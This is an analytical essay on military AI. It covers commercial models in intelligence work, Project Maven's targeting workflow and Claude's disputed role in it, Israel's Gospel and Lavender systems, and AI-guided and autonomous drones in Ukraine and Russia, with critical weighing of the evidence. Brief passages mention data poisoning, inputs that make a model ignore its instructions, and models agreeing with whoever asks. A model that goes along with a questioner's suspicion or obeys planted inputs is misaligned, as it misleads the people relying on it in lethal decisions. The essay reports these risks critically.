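In *Mind the Gap* (2024), the AI safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf and her colleagues Myers West and Whittaker argue that governments have worried too much about AI helping people to build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. They want more attention to intelligence, surveillance and target selection, where armies already use AI. Their main claims are that commercial models spread these capabilities and weaken the armed forces that adopt the models.

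The first claim rests on personal data. Developers train commercial models on text and images from the web, which include a lot of information about private people that is useful to anyone compiling a list of targets. Almost anyone can use these models, including hostile states. Khlaaf and colleagues add that keeping the weights secret offers little protection, because attackers can recover training data and copy a model's behaviour only by asking it questions. They therefore suggest removing personal data from commercial training sets and separating military AI from commercial models.

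The paper is right that the capability spreads, but probably wrong about the main reason. In the Israeli cases, the personal information came from intercepted calls and surveillance files. The commercial tools supplied the ability to transcribe, translate and search, and would have worked just as well if their developers had removed all information about private people from the training data. Keeping model weights secret is also more useful than the paper suggests. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, one of the studies it cites, recovered only part of a model, and OpenAI's refusal to let Unit 8200 run its model offline was a real obstacle to the unit's first plan.

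Their argument about weaknesses is stronger. Developers take training data from millions of web pages, and an adversary can plant misleading material on some of them. Attackers can also write inputs that make a model ignore its instructions or give wrong answers. Military buyers normally want to trace every component of a system to its source, which nobody can do for a model trained on much of the internet and corrected by a large, anonymous workforce. An enemy who knows that software processes his intercepted messages could write some of them to mislead it.

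Khlaaf and colleagues acknowledge that a purely military model would not solve all of these problems, since it would still make mistakes and could leak its training data. Unit 8200's model, for example, avoids a commercial supplier, but its training data consists largely of private conversations, and anyone who gained access to the model might be able to extract some of them.

The evidence from GenAI.mil supports one reply to *Mind the Gap*, that most military use of language models is office work, if use is measured by the number of users. But that count leaves out everyone on classified networks, and it gives a clerk who drafts a budget the same weight as an analyst who reads intercepts. One mistranslated call could matter more than thousands of bad job descriptions, which harm hardly anybody and which a reviewer can correct.

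The line between the two kinds of work is also less clear than the reply suggests. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, warns against treating military logistics software as just another productivity tool, because it shapes how an army operates. The American military's logistics agency alone cites more than 200 uses for AI. RUSI also says that sifting intercepted messages in several languages is a use that gets too little attention, though it thinks scattered and incomplete data make this difficult on classified systems.

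### Evidence about secret use

Reporters have come closest to documenting the secret uses. The Associated Press interviewed six current and former members of the Israeli army and 14 current and former employees of technology companies, and checked their accounts against internal documents. Such interviews can establish that a practice exists and how it went wrong on a particular day, but they can't give an error rate. Most of the sources were anonymous, and people who worry about a system may be more willing to talk to a journalist than people who are happy with it.

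The company data has a different weakness, because it gives the increase in use without the starting figure. Israeli military use of Microsoft and OpenAI's AI tools reached nearly 200 times its pre-war level in March 2024, but that could mean heavy use by a few offices or use across the whole army. The increase also covers AI use in general, so it doesn't show how many calls the army translated.

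Contracts and purchase records are better evidence of who bought a service than of how it was used. One Microsoft contract with Israel's defence ministry was worth $133 million over three years, and the military's agreements included at least 635 separate subscriptions, some under the names of units such as 8200. These records are strong evidence that an intelligence unit was a customer, but they don't show whether it used a subscription to translate intercepts or to store payroll files. An army that downloads a free model may leave no purchase record.

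Official announcements are most reliable about what an armed force wants people to know, such as the launch of a platform or the names of its suppliers. Governments have little reason to publicise a secret use, or a translation error that led to a strike, so a lack of announcements is poor evidence that these things haven't happened.

Even a supplier may need help to find out how a customer uses its services. Microsoft ordered an outside inquiry after the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200 was storing a huge number of intercepted Palestinian calls on Azure. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the initial findings led Microsoft to cut off the unit's access to some cloud storage and AI services.

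## How AI targeting systems work in use

Targeting systems can take in translated phone calls along with other kinds of data. The American military's Maven Smart System shows satellite pictures, drone video, radar data and the positions of friendly troops on one map. In the same program, an officer can click on a vehicle that the software has outlined, compare the weapons within reach and order a strike. Israel's Lavender instead scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to be militants, according to officers who used it.

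### Project Maven and the platform it produced

People use "Maven" to mean a programme, a set of models or a platform. The programme, Project Maven, began in 2017, and various companies trained its detection models. The platform, Maven Smart System, takes in the output of those models as one feed among many, according to CSIS.

*How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven, describes the project's first demonstration. A colleague of Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the project until 2021, paid a start-up $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone video. The model put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared. The demonstration impressed the deputy defence secretary, who approved the project in April 2017.

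The first models went to Somalia later that year and worked badly. In Hendrix's interview *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026), Manson explains that the detections flickered because the software examined each frame of video separately, so it might recognise an object in one frame and miss it in the next. The analysts found this so distracting that they soon stopped using the software. The team had to work out details such as whether to mark a person with a box or with a blob, which could hide a weapon on his shoulder.

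To attack a lorry that software has detected in a video, somebody needs to know where the lorry is. According to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, the team paired its software with Minotaur, a Navy and Marine Corps tool that calculated an object's coordinates and showed the object on a map. Cukor wanted a map where an officer could click on a dot to target whatever was there. He hoped Google would build it, and when Google left the project he turned to Palantir.

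Project Maven was publicly described as a way to sort through drone footage, but Cukor and his backers meant from the outset to use it to target people and objects, according to Manson's *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare* (2026). The platform had its first big test in 2022, when the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to find Russian forces for Ukraine. Manson says in Bateman and Manson's *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (2026) that the models were not adapted to snow or tanks, so the Americans gathered new pictures and had companies retrain the models overnight. The corps passed on 70 locations on some days and 267 on its busiest, according to Kraus. It called them "points of interest" because "targets" would have implied that the United States was fighting Russia.

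### One target, from detection to damage report

Suppose a missile launcher is parked beside a road in Iran. Public demonstrations and descriptions of Maven Smart System show fairly clearly what would happen next, though real operations may differ.

The launcher may appear in a satellite picture, on radar and in an intercepted message. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had 179 data sources connected to the platform in 2024, and CSIS reports that the number has since grown significantly. Analysts used to consult several separate systems, and sometimes printouts from terminals in different places. Cukor says they spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If that is literally true, software that did all the gathering would let them do 33 times as much analysis, even if it never recognised an object. Much of Maven's benefit may therefore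 come from ordinary software that makes incompatible systems work together.

Next, a computer-vision model finds the launcher in the picture, and the platform draws a yellow box around it. A person confirms or rejects the label. *Kill Chain*, an essay by the historian Kevin Baker in Artificial Bureaucracy, describes how three clicks turn a point on the map into a formal detection and put it in a queue. The queue looks like project-management software, with a column for each stage of the decision, and the launcher's entry moves from left to right as people deal with it.

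After confirming that an object is a launcher, the military still has to decide whether to attack it. Forecast International's *AI in Iran* describes the traditional process for making this decision. Intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets and lists of places, such as schools, that nobody may strike. A specialist matches targets with munitions, a lawyer advises the commander, and planners turn the result into orders for particular units. Maven speeds up parts of this process, but people still have to make the legal judgement.

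The platform then lists the aircraft and other weapons that could reach the launcher. It ranks them by factors such as time to strike, distance and fuel, and an officer chooses one. Depending on who is using it, the software sends the plan either to a more senior officer for approval or directly for execution. After the strike, drones or satellites observe the target again and somebody records the damage. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that the system can review such damage reports and produce new target lists within minutes.

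People seem to vary in how carefully they check the software's suggestions. One officer described approving detections in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." But *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) found that soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps switched off algorithms when they noticed that accuracy had dropped.

A careful check of the yellow box would also miss some of the worst errors. A model can outline a building correctly while an old database wrongly lists it as military, as appears to have happened with a school in the Iranian city of Minab. Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily help, because they may all consult the same wrong database. Artificial Bureaucracy describes the American strike on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. Analysts had a street address for a Yugoslav government office, estimated its position from outdated maps and picked out the embassy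 by mistake. Several reviews missed the error because each relied on the one before. Jon Lindsay, a former Navy intelligence officer who studied the case, calls this "circular reporting".

### What language models add

The platform gained language models in late 2024, years after computer vision. CSIS summarises an account of their uses that Sean Batir gave to Manson. Batir is a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which produces the military's maps and image analysis. By his account, analysts can ask questions in ordinary language, and the model can help them interpret an enemy's intentions and develop possible courses of action. It can also look for patterns over time in thousands of detections from computer-vision models.

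A vision model might find a launcher in Tuesday's picture and again in Thursday's. An officer might then ask a language model which launchers have moved since Tuesday and whether they tend to stop near the same bridge. The officer can't check the answer by looking at one picture, because it depends on many detections and perhaps on written reports. Language models also make things up and, as Manson points out, tend to agree with whoever is asking. An officer who already suspects that launchers stop near the bridge could easily get a convincing but false answer that confirms the suspicion.

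Palantir's documents list several tools of this kind. One lets users analyse documents they upload, and another gives assistants access to an organisation's own information. A third lets people without programming skills build functions around a language model. The documents also list a library of rules on which intelligence the United States may share with its allies. Approving such sharing is office work, but delays can keep an ally from getting intelligence in time to use it.

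### How much Claude contributed in Iran

Early reports gave Claude a large part in the war. The News' *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026) summarises a Washington Post article based on three people familiar with Maven, who said that the system, with Claude embedded in it, was helping to find and prioritise targets in real time. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* adds, from the same newspaper, that the system suggested hundreds of targets, ranked them and gave their coordinates. The Wall Street Journal reported that Central Command used Claude for "target identification" among other things, according to Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*

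Baker thinks the attention to Claude is badly misplaced. He writes in Artificial Bureaucracy that no language model in Maven detects targets, processes radar or pairs weapons with targets, and that the software that does those jobs is years older. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) calls Claude an add-on, something like a sophisticated interface, that does not recommend targets directly. A longer Forecast International article makes the same case, but the same analyst wrote both and took that claim from one journalist at The Economist. The longer article also says its account of Maven's structure is somewhat speculative.

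These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the reports of hundreds of suggested targets describe Maven with Claude inside it and don't establish which part of the system made the suggestions. Manson thinks language models are speeding up the processes that lead to a decision, not finding the targets through computer vision.

That could still make a large difference. Suppose that staff spend one minute confirming a detection and nine minutes reading the related reports and preparing options. A language model that cut the nine minutes to one would let the same staff handle five times as many targets, even if it found none itself. An unnamed official told Manson that computer vision had raised the number of targets the United States could hit in a day from under 100 to 1,000, and that language models had raised it to 5,000, which is the same fivefold increase. Nobody has published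 the measurements behind those numbers, so my example shows only that Baker could be wrong about how much Claude mattered even if he is right about what it did.

### The reported figures

Officials have given more figures in public as the platform has spread, including several at a September conference covered in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

| Figure | Who gave it | Main limit |
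|---|---|---|
| About 20 people matched a cell of more than 2,000 | Probasco, after interviews with people she doesn't name | Comes from exercises, with no stated measure of performance |
| 1,000 targets struck in the first 24 hours of the Iran war | US Central Command | Counts strikes, not targets that Maven found |
| 13,000 targets struck in 38 days | The Pentagon's AI chief, in Harper | Same problem |
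| Capacity for 5,000 targets a day | An unnamed official, in Manson | Far above any reported daily number of strikes |
| Over 100,000 users, up from about 50,000 in January 2026 | A deputy undersecretary of defence, in Harper | Doesn't separate targeting from other work |
| $2.3 billion requested for 2027 | Pentagon budget documents, in CSIS | Also pays for another platform, the Joint Fires Network |

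The comparison between 20 people and 2,000 is probably the most quoted, but the published evidence for it is limited. Probasco and her colleagues interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and watched one development exercise. They left out the system's details because the military was still using it, so readers can't tell whether the small team matched the larger one in speed, number of targets or accuracy. Later versions are more definite. Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* says the 20 soldiers handled a workload equivalent to that of 2,000 people.

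The larger cell worked in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, with real enemies and civilians, while the smaller one fired at practice targets. Computers, networks and satellites also improved greatly in the twenty years between them, so AI doesn't account for all of the gain in efficiency. Matching the speed of 2003 also doesn't guarantee good results. Marc Garlasco, who ran the Pentagon's targeting of Iraqi leaders that year, recommended 50 strikes, and none killed the intended person.

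The strike figures from Iran are reliable as counts, but they don't show much about how far Maven contributed. Planners can choose the targets for the opening of a war long in advance, and Manson distinguishes those from targets that people find during the fighting. Separate figures for the two would be much more informative than the total. The 13,000 strikes in 38 days also average only about 340 a day, which casts some doubt on the practical value of a capacity of 5,000 a day. Aircraft, munitions and the supply of worthwhile targets may have become the limit.

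Army leaders have a more ambitious goal of making 1,000 decisions an hour on whether to choose or dismiss a target, or one every 3.6 seconds. If a cell of 20 people shared the work equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

### Whether to call it a targeting system

Forecast International argues that "AI targeting system" is the wrong name for Maven, since only some of its components are AI and the organisation around them matters more. In October 2026 the Marine Corps extended access to authorised personnel at every level. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) quotes the Corps' message, which describes Maven even more broadly, as a commercial software platform that supports "all Joint functions".

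General Chris Donahue, who commanded the 18th Airborne Corps when it was helping Ukraine, took the opposite view. According to Kraus, he agreed with Manson that Maven was a weapons system and added that all of this would eventually become automated.

"Targeting system" still seems the right term for Maven when people use it to work on targets, whether or not every component is AI. Donahue's term goes further than the public evidence supports, because a person still approves each strike and a separate weapon carries it out. But he had used the system in a war, and his answer counts against the idea that Maven is just a map with extra features.

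### Gospel and Lavender

Israel's best-known targeting systems are Gospel, which recommends buildings and other structures to attack, and Lavender, which marked people. The Israeli army said on its website in 2023 that Gospel extracts intelligence quickly and automatically and gives a recommendation to an analyst, who makes his own identification. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that in the 2021 war a targeting machine produced 100 new targets a day in Gaza, where the army had previously found about 50 a year. The army has not published a full list of Gospel's inputs.

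Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from an April 2024 investigation by +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said Lavender learned from data on known members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad, then searched surveillance data on most of Gaza's population for similar characteristics. It gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100. Early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

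The investigation also drew on a book about building such a machine, written by the commander of Unit 8200, the Israeli interception unit. His examples of suspicious features include belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. Some of these would also be common among people fleeing a war.

The officers said analysts used Lavender as an aid at first. About two weeks into the war, the army allowed wide use of Lavender's lists after staff had checked a sample of several hundred names and judged about 90% of them correct. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. At that pace, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours.

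Responsible Statecraft mistakenly describes the errors as a 10% false positive rate. The officers meant that about 10% of the people Lavender marked were not militants, which would be 3,700 people if the sample was typical. As a share of the roughly two million people in Gaza who were not militants, that is a false positive rate of less than 0.2%. A detector with a very low false positive rate can still put thousands of innocent people on a list when it screens a whole population.

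The army rejected the central claim, saying it did not use AI to identify militants or predict whether somebody was one. It described the system in question as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it could attack. It said analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that an attack met the requirements of international law.

The two accounts may differ partly over what counts as identifying someone. A ranked database does not order a strike, but if officers attack the people at the top after 20 seconds of review, it works as a target list even if the army doesn't call it one. The army's denial that it uses prediction is harder to accept. The Guardian later found a recording of a talk from early 2023 in which Unit 8200's head of AI described using machine learning to find unknown members of a militant group from the known ones. He also said that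 people made the final decisions. The recording supports the claim that such a tool existed, but not the reported review time, which comes from the officers' own accounts.

### Finding an object and scoring a person

An essay from the Hoover Institution distinguishes software that recognises objects from software that finds patterns in data too large for people to search. Maven's detection models recognise objects, while Lavender, as the officers describe it, looked for patterns. An analyst who doubts that a yellow box contains a launcher can look at the picture again or ask for a better one, but nobody can see from a phone record whether a person belongs to an armed group.

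The answer also depends on how "Hamas operative" is defined. One officer complained to +972 Magazine that the people who trained Lavender used the term loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. A model trained on that data will learn to mark other civil defence workers too. People must also choose the score at which someone becomes a target, because a scale of 1 to 100 has no natural cut-off. Lowering the cut-off immediately produces more names, with no new intelligence about anyone.

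A score can also be assigned to the wrong person. The system tracks a phone, which may be carried by the target's brother or by somebody who bought it second-hand. Object detectors make similar errors, such as mistaking a water tank for a missile, but a close look will usually show which it is. Establishing a person's innocence may take days of investigation, which a 20-second check leaves out.

American software can also find connections between people, and computer vision can detect people, so the contrast is between tasks rather than countries. Language models blur that contrast, because someone could ask one to look for patterns in reports about people as easily as in detections of lorries.

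### Users, sellers and unnamed sources

Armed forces keep targeting secret because an enemy who knew exactly what the software looks for could hide from it. Project Maven has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years, and its budget is classified. Manson told Hendrix that when she asked Central Command about Iran, it confirmed that it used AI tools but did not name Maven. Official openness may be shrinking. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reports that experts have urged the Pentagon's renamed AI office to share more with the public, as its predecessor did.

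Most of the remaining sources have something to gain. Palantir supplied the demonstrations and some of the documents behind the best public description of Maven, and officials who praise the platform are also asking Congress to pay for it. CSIS repeats the claim that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigour, but does not measure rigour. The unnamed critics may be unrepresentative too.

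Such sources are quite reliable on what the software can do. Soldiers, sellers and sceptics all describe the same map, boxes and ranked weapons, and they are unlikely to have all invented them. Statements that hurt the speaker's own side also deserve extra weight, such as the accounts by Project Maven's people of the failures in Somalia. Claims about performance deserve much less weight. Several articles repeat the comparison of 20 people with 2,000, but it comes from a single paragraph, so this is another case of circular reporting.

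The evidence is weakest on how people use these systems in a real war, which matters most for deciding whether they are still in charge. RUSI considers the degree of human oversight in Iran unclear. Data from the platform could probably answer much of this question, because every target moves through its columns one stage at a time. Records of how long officers spent on each target and how many they rejected would be more useful than many more interviews, but the Pentagon has not released any such records.

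## How drones came to steer themselves to a target

Maven sends an officer's decision to a weapon that somebody else operates, whereas a small attack drone carries the camera, tracking software and explosive together. It often costs less than a laptop. In Ukraine, a person still chooses most targets, and software steers only the last part of the flight. Soldiers and manufacturers both say this makes a hit several times more likely, but they haven't published the counts behind their figures. There is also some evidence that a few drones have selected targets without a person choosing them.

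### Targets, spy planes and toys

The first drones in wide use were targets. In 1935 Britain began flying the Queen Bee, a radio-controlled biplane, so that anti-aircraft gunners had something realistic to shoot at. The word "drone" probably started as a play on its name. In the United States, Reginald Denny, a British actor who sold model aircraft from a hobby shop in Hollywood, persuaded the Army to buy radio-controlled models for the same purpose. His company made about 15,000 during the Second World War.

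Armed forces later put cameras on target drones. The Firebee, an American jet-powered target drone of the 1950s, became the Lightning Bug, which flew more than 3,000 reconnaissance missions in the Vietnam War. The Predator began as a reconnaissance aircraft in the 1990s, and the United States armed it with missiles in 2001. Each Predator cost millions of dollars and needed a runway, a ground crew and a satellite link.

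Civilian industry and hobbyists made drones cheap. An autopilot keeps an aircraft level and on course by reading motion sensors many times a second and correcting the controls. The phone industry had driven the price of these sensors down to a few dollars. In 2009, hobbyists released ArduPilot, a free autopilot program. In 2013, the Chinese company DJI released the Phantom, a camera drone that a beginner could fly out of the box. Both relied on GPS, a military system, to find their position.

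After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Ukrainian forces used these civilian products in combat. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by Kateryna Bondar, says that Ukrainian soldiers call DJI's Mavic the "iPhone of drones" because it stabilises itself. They also fly very large numbers of first-person-view (FPV) drones, which hobbyists developed for racing. The pilot wears goggles that show the view from the drone's camera and crashes the drone, which carries an explosive, into the target.

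The American company Skydio designed its X2 drone around US military requirements from the early 2010s, but Russian jamming defeated it. The X2's replacement, which mainly serves commercial and public-safety needs, resists jamming and can fly without GPS. Its target recognition grew out of software that Skydio first developed in 2014 and used to follow athletes. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company The Fourth Law, previously co-founded a business selling cameras that let people watch their pets and throw them treats. He told NPR that he now makes "cameras that fling explosives" (*How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*, 2026).

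### What happens when the pilot lets go

An FPV pilot depends on a radio link, which hills and buildings can block. Portable jammers drown it out within 200 to 300 metres of a valuable vehicle or bunker, where the pilot needs it most. CSIS also reports delays of two to three seconds, during which a lorry travelling at 60 km/h moves 33 to 50 metres.

Terminal guidance lets a drone continue an attack after losing its radio link, because the camera and the computer that handles the last part of the steering are both on board. The pilot flies to the area, finds an object on the video and marks it, usually by placing a cursor over it and flipping a switch. A detector can suggest the object by drawing a box around it. The software then looks for the same object in each new frame and updates its position, and the autopilot steers towards it.

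Software can follow an object without identifying it. The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes a test by NORDA Dynamics, a Ukrainian company that calls its version of this software "pixel lock". The unarmed drone chased a black car along farm tracks for half an hour, whatever the driver did, and the pilot took back control each time it was about to hit the car. At one point he turned the drone round, and the screen gave him the option to lock on to the van he was sitting in.

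Weapons that lock on to a target in a camera image are much older than these drones. The Walleye bomb, which the US Navy used in Vietnam in 1967, carried a television camera. The pilot chose an aiming point on a screen, released the bomb and flew away. The Javelin anti-tank missile has done something similar with an infrared image since the 1990s. Rich armies already had this kind of guidance, and the technology that came back from the civilian world mainly made it cheaper. A Javelin now costs well over $100,000, while The Fourth Law's guidance module costs $50 to $100.

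A consumer drone that films a cyclist works in much the same way. The user taps the cyclist on a phone screen, the software follows her from frame to frame, and the autopilot steers accordingly. The NZ Herald carried a story in which the head of the Ukrainian company Vyriy demonstrated a weapon by riding a motorcycle down a dirt path with a drone locked on to him, and the scene looked much like a consumer drone filming a rider.

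The main difference is that the sports drone's autopilot keeps a set distance from the cyclist and avoids trees, while the attack drone's autopilot steers into its target. A sports drone that loses its link normally stops or flies home, but the attack drone keeps flying toward the target. The attack drone also carries an explosive, often a thermal camera, and sometimes a detector trained on military vehicles. A programmer who understands the sports version would still find most of the software familiar.

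### How often guided drones hit

One attack near the Russian border shows why soldiers want terminal guidance. A Ukrainian pilot had tried twice to hit some warehouses with ordinary FPV drones, but jammers had stopped both drones. Another pilot, Lipa, then used a Bumblebee, a drone from a venture led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Lipa and his navigator agreed on a building, and Lipa switched on terminal guidance. The drone lost contact on the way down but still hit the building's wall. Nobody could say whether the explosion hurt any Russian soldiers.

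The most quoted figures come from CSIS, which says guidance raises the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. Several people from different Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed with these figures. Their agreement is stronger evidence than a single manufacturer's claim, but the figures are still estimates, and some of those people sell the technology.

| Figure | Source | What it measures |
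|---|---|---|
| 10–20% success without guidance, 70–80% with it | Soldiers and company staff, in CSIS | Shared estimates, with no published count |
| 10–15% success for most FPV missions, 30–50% for highly skilled pilots | Front-line operators, in CSIS | Operators' own experience |
| 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in Ukraine's first large purchase, begun in 2024 | CSIS | Purchases, about 0.5% of that year's drones |
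| More than 1,000 Bumblebee combat flights by spring 2025 | The maker's pamphlet, in The New York Times | Flights, including misses |
| More than 50,000 NORDA modules by the end of 2025 | The New York Times | Deliveries to front-line units |

CSIS puts the improvement at three to four times, though its ranges imply anywhere from 3.5 times, if the rate rises from 20% to 70%, to eight times, if it rises from 10% to 80%. The gain over highly skilled pilots is much smaller, about 1.4 to 2.7 times, so much of the benefit may come from making an average pilot nearly as good as an expert. That would fit the study's finding that soldiers can learn to use the autonomous functions in less than a day.

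The two rates may not count the same thing either. CSIS gives the low rate for ordinary drones as a share of missions but doesn't say exactly what the 70–80% for guided drones is a share of. If it counts only drones that got close enough to lock on, the comparison makes guidance look much more effective than it is. Suppose an army launches 100 guided drones. Forty crash, lose their signal or find nothing to attack, and of the 60 that lock on, 45 hit. The success rate is 75% of the drones that locked on but 45% of those launched.

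"Success" is also loosely defined. CSIS says current systems get within what operators call a "reasonable impact radius", so a drone will probably hit a tank but not necessarily at its weakest point.

An army may not need to know exactly how much the module improves the hit rate before buying it. If an ordinary drone costs $500 and the module adds $75, the module pays for itself once it raises the hit rate by more than 15% in relative terms, for example from 12% to 14%. Buying it could therefore make sense even if the claimed improvement is badly exaggerated.

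Exaggerated figures matter more when people use them to forecast the course of a war. Breaking Defense (2025) reported Bondar's estimate that Ukraine wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025, or about a million. The article suggested a twelvefold increase in killing power. But if half the drones became three or four times as likely to hit and the other half stayed the same, total hits would be only 2 to 2.5 times as high.

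### Failures and limits

A captain in Ukraine's Khartia Brigade and other technicians told The New York Times that AI-enhanced weapons tend to be brittle and less accurate than weapons under skilled human control. This seems to contradict the hit rates of 70–80% for AI-guided drones and 30–50% for manually piloted ones, but both could be true. A good pilot may well beat the software on a clear day without jamming, but may be unable to hit anything near a jammer. The average hit rates therefore depend on how much jamming there was, which the published figures leave out.

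Bad weather shortens the range at which software can find a target. According to The Fourth Law's own figures, reported by DroneXL (2026), an interceptor (a drone that attacks other drones) can detect a target 1 km away in ideal conditions but only 300 metres away in poor weather. If drones that attack vehicles lose range to the same extent, a drone in fog could reach the edge of a jammer's coverage before it found a target to lock on to. Decoys and camouflage also cause problems, and CSIS says developers have to keep retraining their models on new images. NORDA's test avoided most of these difficulties because it used a single car in daylight, with no power lines or branches in the way.

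Even so, use of these drones has grown quickly. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, says Russia and Ukraine have worked on machine vision for drones since at least mid-2023, but it wrote in the heading of its review that the battlefield AI revolution was "not here yet". By July 2026, Trench Art had published *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, about the Hornet, a drone that attacks lorries on Russian supply routes. The Hornet costs $6,000 and can fly more than 100 km, according to Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*.

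Growth has been slower in air defence. AI-driven systems had destroyed only dozens of Russian drones by June, according to JL's *AI Is Making Ukraine Anti-Drone Systems Faster, More Accurate and Deadlier* (2026), a blog summary of a New York Times story. At the end of 2025, drones under full human control were still far more common than semi-autonomous ones and caused most of the wounds.

### Following a target and choosing one

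In all the attacks described so far, a person decided what to hit. Much less public information exists about drones that select their own targets, and it helps to separate the decisions a person still makes from those left to software.

| A person chooses | Software chooses | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The object | The path to it | Many attacks and demonstrations that reporters have watched |
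| A place, such as a petrol station | Which object there to hit | A Russian attack in July 2026 |
| An area | Anything there that it recognises as a target | A drone maker's account of a Ukrainian test in 2024 |

The Russian case is the better documented of the two in which software helped choose the target. On 6 July 2026 a small Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reports that Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators concluded that people had programmed the drone to fly to the station and that it chose its exact target there, most likely propane tanks. The drone missed that target and hit a wall.

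Investigators found that the drones in these attacks had cameras but no antennas, so nobody could have been steering them. They carried Nvidia Jetson Orin computers, from the same family of small boards that researchers use to find weeds in soybean fields. The computer from the fatal attack was unencrypted, and officials said they found stored pictures of the terrain and code showing which objects the drone could recognise. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) adds that the drone flew in a group of about six, none of which sent radio signals.

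This is good evidence that no pilot was flying the drone, but weaker evidence that it chose a target. A drone without an antenna could also have flown to a preprogrammed point, and a Jetson board can run many kinds of software. The claim that it chose a target depends on the code, which only the Ukrainian side has examined. Reporters photographed the boards in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed what they were, but the published article doesn't show the wreckage of the drone that killed three people.

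The Ukrainian test left far more to the software. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns a drone company, told New Scientist that in 2024 his drones went to the front line in what he called "Terminator mode", to kill everything they found in a particular area. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports that ten quadcopters were sent towards the front near Bakhmut and killed two Russian soldiers. The company hasn't repeated the trial, according to AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*.

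Kokhanovskyy, who made the drones, said they had no video feed or other link, so they couldn't have sent back pictures of what they attacked. Evidence of the two deaths would have to come from another source, but the public story rests on his account. He gave it at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) still treated the killings as unconfirmed in August.

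If these accounts are right, the drones in both cases were autonomous weapons. Ukraine says that Russia has been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026, and Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, has said that Ukraine is testing its own in Crimea.

Some drones that people call autonomous don't choose their own targets. Nick Turse, introducing Gordon's *It's Time to Rein in Lethal AI Drones* (2026) in The Intercept, mentions a reported Ukrainian plan to close Moscow's airports with about 1,000 AI-guided drones a night. Each drone would compare its camera view with stored aerial maps and dive when it saw something resembling the picture of its target. Planners would have chosen that target beforehand, as they do for a cruise missile. Turse's worry about passengers and airport staff would still apply, because a drone can hit the right building and kill people inside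 it.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

In September 2026 US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which is meant to bring together and improve the military's drone operations (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). It will focus on autonomous and robotic systems across all the services, with a planned start in late 2027 (Trevithick, 2026, *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon*). Two months after the announcement, an internal memo set deadlines for the work (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

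The plan shows that the Pentagon expects drones to matter a great deal, but we can't tell from its name who will choose the targets. CSIS found that people in Ukraine often call any unmanned system "autonomous", even those a pilot flies by hand, and the American command will presumably be responsible for many piloted systems too.

### Videos, wreckage and sales figures

Videos of attacks are common but easy to misread. In April 2026, Ukraine's Azov Brigade posted one in which a red square marks a Russian truck before a Hornet hits it. The video is good evidence that the drone can hit a truck, but it doesn't show whether a person or the software selected that truck. It also doesn't show how many other Hornets missed, and units have little reason to post their failures.

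Makers' figures need care because makers want orders and investment. Ukraine's government wants money and weapons from its allies, and it also benefits from publicising Russian attacks on civilians. Their claims may still be true, but they are more credible when someone not involved in the sale can check them, as Nvidia did when it identified its own product in the photographs.

Enemy assessments are useful for the same reason. Russian specialists who took apart a damaged Bumblebee wrote in an internal report that it had the faults of a prototype, but predicted that the technology would prove effective. They had no reason to promote an American-backed drone to their own commanders. Their report can't provide a hit rate, because that would require a record of every launch, including drones that never came near a target.

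## What tests and casualty records show about AI targeting

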